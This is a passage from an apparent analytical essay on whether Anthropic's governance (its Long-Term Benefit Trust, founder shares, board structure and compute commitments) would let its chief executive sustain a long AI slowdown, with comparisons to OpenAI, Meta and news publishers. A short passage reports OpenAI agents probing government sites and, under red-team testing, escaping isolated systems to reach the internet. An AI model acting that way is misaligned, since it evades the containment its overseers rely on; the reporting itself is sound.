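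Even if the founders won a shareholder vote and got Amodei his job back, it might be too late to save the slowdown. Directors can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, while a listed company usually needs weeks to organise a shareholder vote. In the meantime, an interim chief executive could resume training or release the model.

The board could also obstruct a change to the charter, because Delaware law requires the directors to propose the change before shareholders vote on it, and the trust's four directors could refuse. When loops examined the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, the only relevant provision allowed the trust's Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock if the trust consented. From this, loops inferred that any way to override the trust must be in the trust agreement.

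That agreement had never been published when loops urged Anthropic to release it, which the company did nineteen days later. Rijo lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the 33 exhibits filed with the prospectus on October 26. Outsiders can therefore now read the trust's rules, although they still cannot see how the trustees use them.

### If the founders fall out

Amodei also depends on his co-founders. If four of the seven turned against him, they could use the Class F share to replace both Amodeis on the board and choose a third director who shared their view. That would give them three of the board's seven votes, and they would need a fourth, from one of the trust's directors, to dismiss him as chief executive.

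If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose 60% of Class A votes favour an investor's candidate. The candidate then receives

(60% × 49.9) + (60% × 50.1) = 60%

of all the general votes and wins. The founders' majority has no effect, and Class A shareholders fill the three seats.

If all seven founders vote between two options, one option will get a majority. A deadlock becomes more likely if there are three candidates, or if one founder leaves and the other six split evenly. A founder who disliked a slowdown but did not want to vote openly against Amodei could also abstain, and if the other six then split three to three, stock market investors would decide.

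Investors would still be one seat short of a majority. The table shows how close each group could come to removing the chief executive without the others, assuming the trust can fill all its seats.

| Who turns against Amodei | Seats they can fill | Could their directors dismiss him? |
|---|---:|---|
| Class A shareholders, with the founders united behind him | 0 of 7 | No |
| Four or more founders | 3 of 7 | Only with one of the trust's directors |
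| Class A shareholders, with the founders deadlocked | 3 of 7 | Only with one of the trust's directors |
| The trust | 4 of 7 | Yes |

This gives Amodei a second protection that Zuckerberg and Musk lack. If either of them lost his voting majority, ordinary shareholders could elect the whole board. At Anthropic, shareholders would still have to persuade someone chosen by the trust. The drawback for Amodei is that he can lose his job even while he and his co-founders remain united, which could not happen to Zuckerberg or Musk.

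The founders have shown little sign of splitting. Reuters describes them as a close-knit group, some of whom have known each other for more than a decade, and all seven are still at the company. But their friendship has not been tested by a year-long halt that wiped out half of the company's value.

### When fewer than three founders remain

The Class F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Five of the seven would have to leave, which could happen gradually through retirement or suddenly if they resigned together.

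If the trust dismissed Amodei, the founders would be better placed to fight for him with most of them still at the company. Resigning together could end their voting majority three months later, leaving the trust as the only body with special rights over the board. They could still threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did, but they would lose more by carrying out the threat than an ordinary employee would.

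Naming successors might avoid the problem. Dina reports that each founder can name successors in a confidential, ranked list, and according to Reuters' account of the draft prospectus, these successors count towards the minimum of three. The founders' control could then last well beyond their careers. But the lists are a weak guarantee of a slowdown that needs to last decades, because a successor need not share Amodei's views on safety and the public cannot examine the choice in advance.

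After the Class F share ends, Class A shareholders will elect directors to the three seats that the founders now control. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another reprint of a Reuters report, the board will then become staggered, with three groups of directors elected in different years. With seven seats, the groups would have two, two and three members.

The staggered terms would slow investors down, but the trust's four seats would matter more. If one of the three shareholder seats came up for election each year, a hostile investor who won every contest would need three annual meetings to fill all three, and the investor's directors would still be outnumbered four to three. A chief executive with the trust's support could wait out such a campaign. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

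If the Class T share were gone as well, the staggered board would be the main defence. An investor with a majority of the votes could win two seats at the first annual meeting and two more at the second, enough to dismiss the chief executive. Depending on the date of the first meeting, that could take little more than a year. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, but the investor's new directors would have wide discretion in interpreting them.

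### The people on the trust

By late October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The other two were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

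Anthropic defends this arrangement by arguing that people with no financial stake in the company should choose most of its directors. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees hold no equity and are independent of its management and investors. Investors and employees with a lot of stock would have a financial reason to press for a release that earned billions, while trustees would gain nothing from it.

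The trustees also differ from the independent directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and then had to run a company in revolt. The trustees choose directors and leave them to run the company. Popular AI points out that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. The two accounts are consistent if the trust acts through its directors. According to loops, Anthropic has to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trust's directors a chance to intervene.

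This is useful only if the trustees understand what they are told. A warning that a new model has dangerous abilities would come from Anthropic's staff, and the four trustees, a physicist, an economist, a health executive and a foreign policy expert, would have trouble checking it themselves. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four is known mainly for work on it. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, includes Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who have both done technical research on AI safety.

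The trustees' lack of AI expertise could help or hurt Amodei in a dispute over a slowdown. If they could not judge the evidence themselves, they might trust him because he has spent years studying the subject, or they might listen to a confident rival inside the company who said the tests were wrong. The board has a safety and risk committee, but according to KSL its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, who are not AI researchers either.

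The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote. Zinner reports that they serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require all its members to be independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. Advance notice would give her time to argue against a prospective trustee who might want to dismiss her brother, the chief executive, but would not by itself let her block the appointment.

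Short terms also make trustees easy to replace. A trustee who had strongly defended or attacked Amodei's slowdown could fail to win the others' support for another year. With four trustees in place, three would form a majority and could shape the trust and, through it, the majority of Anthropic's board. Whether Amodei stayed could therefore depend on very few people changing their minds.

The trust's membership has already changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but he was not on the October list of trustees. Stubbs joined in October, shortly before the company published its prospectus. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the stock market listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's governance. The trustees who would judge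 a long slowdown may have had little time to get to know Amodei or each other.

The trust's designers called it a modest experiment, and it has not yet been tested by a long slowdown. Amodei delayed training by at least six weeks in November 2026, and nobody on the board is known to have objected. But such a short delay is little evidence of what four trustees would do after a year of falling revenue.

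### Two publishers with similar protections

News companies have used trusts and special shares for decades to protect a public mission from the stock market. Their experience is mildly discouraging for a chief executive, because these structures protected the newspaper or news agency but not the person in charge.

At the New York Times Company, a family trust holds most of a special class of stock that elects about 70% of the board. The trust belongs to descendants of Adolph Ochs, who bought the paper in 1896, and its main purpose is to preserve the paper's independence. In 2007 an investment fund run by Morgan Stanley campaigned against this structure. Shareholders withheld about 42% of the votes for the directors the public could elect, but the family kept control and the fund sold its stake that autumn.

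Reuters took a different approach when it listed in 1984. It gave a single Founders Share to a company run by trustees, who could use it to outvote all other shareholders if anyone tried to take over the news agency. The trustees did not choose the directors. Their job was to protect principles of independence and freedom from bias that dated from 1941. When the Canadian publisher Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, the trustees agreed to the deal after Thomson accepted those principles, and the combined company kept the Founders Share.

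Both companies changed their chief executive in December 2011. Janet Robinson left the *Times* abruptly after seven years in the job, in what reporters described as a dismissal. Thomson Reuters replaced Tom Glocer, who had run Reuters before the merger, after disappointing sales in its financial business. Neither the family trust nor the Founders Share was meant to keep chief executives in office.

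Anthropic's trust has more power over the chief executive than the Reuters trustees had, because it chooses most of the board. In that respect it is closer to the *Times* family trust, but the Ochs descendants own part of the paper and receive dividends from it, so they would lose money if its editors turned down profitable business for the sake of the mission. Anthropic's trustees have no such financial stake, which makes it easier for them to support a slowdown but also easier to replace the chief executive.

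## What can force a protected leader to speed up?

Public investors cannot vote Dario Amodei out of Anthropic, but the company still owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power, and most of its customers can leave at short notice. Anthropic has enough cash to hold back a flagship model for six months. A halt of several years would be far harder to pay for, and no leading AI company has tried one.

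### What Anthropic owes for computing power

AI companies have to reserve chips and data centres years before they know how many customers they will have. If they reserve too little, they lose customers to competitors, and if they reserve too much, they may not earn enough to pay for it. Amodei described this problem in December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*.

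Reports of how much Anthropic has promised to pay vary widely because they count different contracts. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, give $417 billion, which covers leases of computing equipment and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Most of the gap seems to come from cloud computing, which Anthropic buys as a service. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports at least $475 billion of these purchases. Together, the leases and purchases come to

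$417 billion + $475 billion = $892 billion

which is close to the $895.4 billion that EconoTimes reports from one of Anthropic's filings. Mowshowitz's lower total probably leaves out the newest leases. By June 30, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Adding those to the $475 billion gives about $796 billion. In the filing of November 10 the total was $900.9 billion, with some payments due as late as 2045.

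Delaying a model would not reduce most of this bill. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) looked at seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. The company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion even if it never uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

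### A six-month delay in figures

Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the 12 months from October 2026, or about $35.4 billion in six months if the payments are evenly spread. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Suppose it had held back its flagship model from October and its revenue had stopped growing. Over six months it would have fallen short by

$35.4 billion − (2 × $16.8 billion) = $1.8 billion

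before paying its staff and other costs. Anthropic could have covered that easily. Tully reports that it had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing, enough to pay the six-month bill more than three times over with no revenue at all.

Investors would probably care more about the lost growth. Revenue rose by about 45% in the third quarter. If it would otherwise have kept rising at that rate for two more quarters, the delay would have cost

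$16.8 billion × (1.45 + 1.45²) − $33.6 billion = $26.1 billion

in sales. This is probably too high, since Anthropic itself expects its growth to slow, and its existing models would go on attracting some new customers.

The computing bill becomes a much bigger problem if the halt goes on. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030. If that includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the remaining $380.9 billion averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in $67 billion a year, $50 billion less than the bill. Tully expected the listing to lift Anthropic's reserves to well over $200 billion. That would cover the gap for about four years, or less once wages for its thousands of staff and other costs are included.

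Anthropic has some room for disappointing sales. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. That margin could also cover a slowdown. But Anthropic has signed several of its largest contracts since then, and if it slowed down during a weak year for sales, the same margin would have to cover both.

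A company that pauses training can also reuse the idle chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models and $2.4 billion on running models for customers, according to Kahn. During a pause, much of the research capacity could serve customers or test models for safety. If Anthropic instead finished a model and withheld it from sale, it would have fewer idle chips but would still lose the sales.

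### Customers, staff and new money

Anthropic's customers could react faster than its suppliers could. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that by June customers had committed to spend about $10.8 billion in the future, less than two months' revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign long contracts with fixed minimum spending. The more customers accept, the longer Anthropic could hold back a model before its revenue fell.

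Anthropic's third quarter suggests how customers might respond to a delay. Its revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, then grew more slowly. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers disliking several new Claude models while being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. So for about three months Anthropic was in roughly the position of a company whose flagship model was late, and its revenue still grew by 45%. A six-month delay might do more damage, because businesses need time to move their software to a competitor's model.

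Staff who own stock would also lose money during a delay, and now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, they can see their losses every day. Even without a revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023, a few senior researchers could leave for competitors each month until the delay ended.

Many employees want a slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. The signatories wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Their support might therefore weaken if their employer were the only one to slow down.

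A slowdown could also make it harder to raise money. Anthropic used to rent nearly all of its equipment, but Tully reports that it now plans to buy the chips for some data centres. Chips and related equipment account for around 80% of the cost of a data centre, so this will require a lot more capital. Anthropic's suppliers also borrow, and Global Data Center Hub points out that they can finance new buildings because Anthropic has promised to pay for them. If a long halt made lenders doubt that promise, suppliers might demand deposits or stricter terms before building more.

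### Suppliers that are also competitors

Elon Musk supplies Anthropic with computing power and competes with it. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX, the owner of xAI, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either company can end it with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic delayed a model, Musk could take back the chips and use them to train xAI's next one. Anthropic could also save about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion, by giving notice on the first day of a six-month delay, though it might struggle to get the capacity back afterwards.

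Google's interests are more mixed, because it supplies chips to Anthropic and owns more than 13% of the company but also sells a competing model, Gemini. If a delay took $100 billion off Anthropic's value, Google would lose about $13 billion on paper but recover some of that from customers who switched to Gemini. It therefore has less reason than an ordinary shareholder to push Anthropic to hurry. Amazon has more reason to, because it sells Claude to its own cloud customers.

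In April 2026 Google committed to invest up to $40 billion more in Anthropic, $30 billion of which depends on Anthropic reaching certain milestones, and Amazon may invest up to another $20 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). If Google's milestones concern sales or new models, a six-month delay could postpone or lose that $30 billion, which would put pressure on Anthropic even if Google had no votes.

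### The dispute with the Defense Department

Governments can also press a company to move faster. After OpenAI paused training in September 2026, Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department earlier that year is the best evidence of what a government might do to a company that refuses it.

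Anthropic had a contract with the US defence department worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, reportedly threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that can compel companies to supply the government. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors, and Anthropic sued.

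The contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Investors do not seem to have held the dispute against Amodei. They valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, and Nolan reports that the valuation had reached $965 billion by early June. Google and Amazon both invested more that spring, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May.

Anthropic was refusing particular uses of a model that it kept selling to everyone else, so investors had little growth to lose. A six-month delay would hurt them more. The government might also object more strongly if officials thought a delay would let China catch up. Hegseth's sanctions would have worked the same way whoever held Anthropic's votes.

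### What happened when companies held back

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview was closer to a slowdown. In April 2026 the company withheld the model from the general public because it was unusually good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so they could fix their software first. No trustee publicly opposed the decision. About two months later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use.

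Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales, and nobody has publicly estimated how much revenue it lost. The $65 billion funding round took place in that period, so the restriction did not scare investors away. It may have attracted some by signaling how capable the model was. A company that withheld a model for a year could not count on that effect lasting.

OpenAI's pause that September was its second in three months. Condon reports that it stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. It resumed about four weeks later, after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that when the company used its strongest models to attack the new defences,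 the models found ways to escape isolated systems and reach the internet. OpenAI therefore had good reasons to pause even if it cared only about its own security.

OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but has not published a figure. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that by mid-September the company had decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Investors therefore also had to wait longer for a chance to sell their shares on the stock market. Altman kept his job through both pauses, but investors had no power to dismiss him.

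Anthropic's November pause is ongoing. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company will not begin *pre-training* its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, but it is too early to tell what the delay will cost.

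In 2021 Google's own research division had a chatbot called LaMDA, which the company kept from the public, partly because it feared that false or offensive answers would damage its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a chatbot called Bard less than three months later. Bard made a factual error in an advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Larry Page and Sergey Brin could have outvoted every other shareholder throughout, which allowed Google to wait but did not make them willing to keep waiting once a competitor had a popular product.

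None of these cases was a long halt. Google withheld LaMDA from the public for more than a year, but it kept developing the technology, and no competitor had a popular chatbot until ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, when it had no product on the market and few customers. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks or a couple of months, and in most of them the company kept selling its existing models. These cases are good evidence that a leader can survive a short slowdown, but they provide very little evidence about a year-long one.

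### Offers to slow down together

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies, including Altman and Musk, joined the call. Huamani and Chan note that the companies could slow their own progress at any time, but that their proposals depend on cooperation and, to some extent, regulation.

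Anthropic took a similar position in its prospectus. By Mowshowitz's reading, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its competitors do, but it will pace its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also told investors that it would lose to competitors if it did not use AI to automate the development of better AI. Five weeks later, it unilaterally delayed training. The prospectus therefore seems to rule out a long slowdown that competitors do not match, but not a short one.

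On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that competition has benefits but companies must make deliberate choices about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify consequences for companies that break the rules.

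OpenAI suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. A limit would stop companies from training a model below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor it well enough.

Anthropic replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own figures for a closely related measure and offered to work on shared ones. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven controlling founders, called OpenAI's data a valuable contribution but thought the measure had serious weaknesses as a limit. It covers only pre-training and leaves out what models learn later through reinforcement learning, such as writing code and solving scientific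 problems. Companies could also game it, and a limit on pre-training would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Computing contracts make this last problem worse. A company that stopped pre-training at the limit would still owe billions of dollars for its chips, so it would have an obvious reason to use them for reinforcement learning. It could then honour the agreement and still build more capable models at nearly full speed. A useful agreement would need to cover both stages.

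EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, reprinted from *The Conversation*, asks whether the September calls were about safety or were a strategic retreat. A company with huge computing bills would benefit if its competitors agreed to spend more slowly. The offer could still be sincere, and a slowdown that saved money would be easier for boards and investors to accept.

### Is competition the real constraint?

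If competition stops companies from slowing down, it may not matter much who owns them. A founder who cannot be dismissed still loses customers during a long halt, and other companies can build the dangerous model anyway. Google's experience with LaMDA supports this view. So do the calls for a slowdown in September. The three leaders who made them all asked for others to slow down too, although they had very different protection from dismissal. Musk controls SpaceX outright, while Altman can be dismissed by a board he does not control.

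Competitors will only make a deal with a leader who can keep it. If Amodei agreed to a year-long pause and his board replaced him after three months, his successor could restart training while the other companies were still paused.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a company values a year-long pause by the whole industry at $20 billion, because it lowers the risk of a disaster, but would lose $60 billion if it paused and another company broke the agreement. If *p* is the chance that somebody breaks it, joining is worthwhile when

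20 × (1 − *p*) > 60 × *p*

which means that *p* must be below 25%. With only one partner, an ordinary chief executive's 4% yearly risk of dismissal would hardly affect the decision. With five partners, each with an independent chance *q* of breaking the agreement, the condition becomes

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ < 25%

and *q* has to be below about 5.6%. Partners whose leaders each faced a 4% risk of dismissal would use up most of that allowance, even if every dismissal ended the pause and nobody broke the agreement for any other reason. If a costly pause doubled the risk to 8%, the agreement would no longer be worth joining. Job security therefore matters more as more companies take part.

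A leader who is secure in the job can still break a promise to slow down. Musk could keep xAI's side of an agreement for as long as he liked, but no shareholder could stop him from abandoning it. Altman is easier to dismiss, but OpenAI's safety committee can block a release that he wants, which might make his promise more believable to a competitor. Competitors would also need to know quickly if anyone had resumed training. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems and data, comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. If other companies did the same, each could rely less on trust in the others' leaders.

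## Does protecting the leader protect the mission?

Job security lets a leader keep to a cautious mission, but it doesn't stop the leader from abandoning it. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened important commitments in 2025 and 2026 while Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were still in charge.

### The case against permanent control

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, two law professors, argued in 2017 that dual-class shares become harder to justify the longer a company has been listed. The person best placed to run the company at the start may no longer be the best choice 20 years later. The founder can also sell shares without losing control, and so bears a shrinking share of the losses from a bad decision. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless the outside shareholders vote to keep them. According to Adams and Ferreira, Bebchuk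 and Kastiel warned in 2026 that the danger would grow as the law relaxed its limits on controllers.

An invented example shows how selling shares changes a founder's incentives. Suppose a founder with ten votes per share would personally pay $200 million to be first to build a superhuman AI, and that rushing would cost the company $2 billion in accidents and lawsuits. A founder with 15% of the equity would bear $300 million of that cost and would not rush. After selling down to 9.5%, the founder would bear only

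9.5% × $2 billion = $190 million

and would go ahead, still with 51% of the votes. The same arithmetic works for caution. A founder who would pay $200 million to avoid releasing a dangerous model would accept a $2 billion delay with the smaller stake but not with the larger one.

The opposing argument is that founders sometimes judge a company's long-term prospects better than its investors do. In Adams and Ferreira's account, a founder with an unusual idea may need years to prove it, and secure control gives them that time. Banning unequal voting rights could also backfire if founders responded by selling less stock to the public. Adams and Ferreira find that two decades of research have not settled whether unequal voting rights raise or lower a company's value.

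Even a clear answer from those studies would not settle the question for AI safety, because they measure what shareholders gain. Bebchuk and Kastiel's remedy would restrain a founder who raced ahead at shareholders' expense, but not one whose racing made shareholders richer.

Mark Zuckerberg has mostly used his freedom to spend more. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter Capital urged Meta to limit its metaverse spending to $5 billion a year and cut its annual capital spending by at least $5 billion. Zuckerberg cut staff, but the metaverse division lost about $16 billion in 2023 and almost $18 billion in 2024. He then spent even more on AI. In October 2025 Meta's shares fell 11% in one day after the company told investors to expect faster growth in spending. Three months later it forecast capital spending of at least $115 billion for 2026, up from about $72 billion. Zuckerberg had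 told an interviewer that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk.

Altimeter wanted better returns, not safer AI, but investors with enough votes might still have made Meta build its data centres more slowly. Outside shareholders push for profit, which usually favours speed but sometimes favours slowing down. Zuckerberg's votes protect him from that pressure either way.

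### What OpenAI changed

Altman has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019, apart from five days in 2023. During his tenure, the company has narrowed the legal priority of its mission and removed the limits on its investors' profits.

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it published contract terms that put the mission first. The later operating agreement made the company's duty to its mission and Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (Not For Private Gain, 2025). The mission took priority in everything the business did until the October 2025 settlement limited that priority to safety and security.

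OpenAI has also reworded its mission. In its 2015 founding certificate, it promised technology that would benefit the public, and said it would try to make that technology open source "when applicable". Its tax filing for 2023 described a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need for financial return. The filing for 2024 left out both "safely" and the phrase about returns. The new wording closely follows the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which also omitted "safely". The change in the directors' duties is much stronger evidence of drift than the removal of that word, which critics cited.

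In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 it argued that donations and capped profits could not meet the cost of building advanced AI. In May 2025 it announced that it was dropping the caps for "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". It said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many companies. Not For Private Gain objected that removing the caps would transfer potentially extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors.

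The caps would have affected investors only if OpenAI had become enormously valuable. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, so a 100-fold cap would have allowed it $1.3 trillion. If it owned 27% of the company, the cap would have begun to matter at a value of

$1.3 trillion / 0.27 = $4.8 trillion

This is an upper estimate, since OpenAI expected later investors to have lower caps. Below that value, Microsoft would have lost as much from a delay as any other shareholder, but above it, a delay that took a few hundred billion dollars off OpenAI's value might have cost Microsoft nothing. OpenAI therefore gave up a rule that could have made investors more patient when its technology had become most powerful.

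### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. In the first version, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

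The promise had exceptions from the start. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic widened them before dropping the promise.

| Date | Anthropic's position on pausing |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | It would pause if safeguards fell behind, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
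| February 2026 | It dropped the general promise and committed to delays only in situations that depend on competitors |
| April 2026 | It added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This delay ends if Anthropic loses the lead. In the second, every competitor with a similar model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither requirement applies if two companies are equally advanced and neither can show its models are safe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not have to.

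When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests had become hard to interpret. Models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It also wrote that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards it expected to need. In the policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition".

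Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old promise distorted the company's work. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have required a pause lasting years, so staff were under pressure to conclude that it had not. He also thought a company pausing alone would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

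Critics replied that Anthropic had never made a real commitment if its leaders could rewrite it at will. One wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promise when choosing careers. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples and had always expected the policy to change dramatically. Another critic's post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic's leaders of having earlier given investors and staff the impression that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI, though an impression is harder to check than a dated policy.

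Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than retaining a promise Anthropic would not honor. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credited it for doing so openly.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic loosened the policy in steps, each at a higher valuation. It also reports that SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the 2024 changes and to 1.7 a year later. The falling grades are useful evidence that outsiders saw the policy weakening. The valuations prove little, because Anthropic's value was rising so quickly that almost any policy change, strict or lax, would have come at a higher valuation than the last.

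Anthropic's legal purpose hardly changed. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 charter promised responsible AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and that later versions promised it for humanity's long-term benefit. Both wordings are broad enough to fit a company whether or not it promises to pause.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could not have vetoed the change under the current rules, which require the board's approval for changes to the policy but only consultation with the trust. The trust may not have controlled the board at the time either. *The Trust*, a website of uncertain reliability, reports that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, seven weeks after the promise was dropped. No trustee is known to have objected.

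Yet Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April and delayed its next training run in November, both after dropping the promise. Amodei could slow down without a rule requiring it, but a successor with different views could decide not to.

### Amoral drift

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term *amoral drift* for the way public companies gradually give up their social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies their theory to OpenAI and Anthropic.

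The original theory starts with a takeover bid. A bidder offers shareholders more than the market price and plans to make the company more profitable by doing something harmful. Take a shareholder who would gain $1,000 by selling and would pay $50,000 to prevent the harm. If the shareholder has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds, the harm counts for only

$50,000 / 10,000 = $5

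in the decision, so the shareholder sells. Others reason the same way and the bid succeeds, even if most of them would have refused it had the choice been theirs alone. Directors who expect such a bid may adopt the harmful policy first to keep control. Many also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise profits.

Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could resist this with unequal votes, a protective charter or a board like a charitable foundation's. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that AI companies instead need protection from *superstakeholders*, employees and suppliers who own equity and whose work the company cannot do without. An ordinary shareholder can vote or sell, but a research team can leave and a cloud provider can withhold computing power.

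OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 fits the theory's account of who has power, since staff and Microsoft defeated a board that answered to no shareholders. It is weaker evidence of drift away from safety, because the directors were not trying to slow anything down.

The removal of OpenAI's profit caps fits less well with the chapter's description of the threat from traditional shareholders as "virtually nonexistent". When OpenAI raised money in March 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investor with no vote on the board, obtained terms that could have cut the round from $40 billion to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year.

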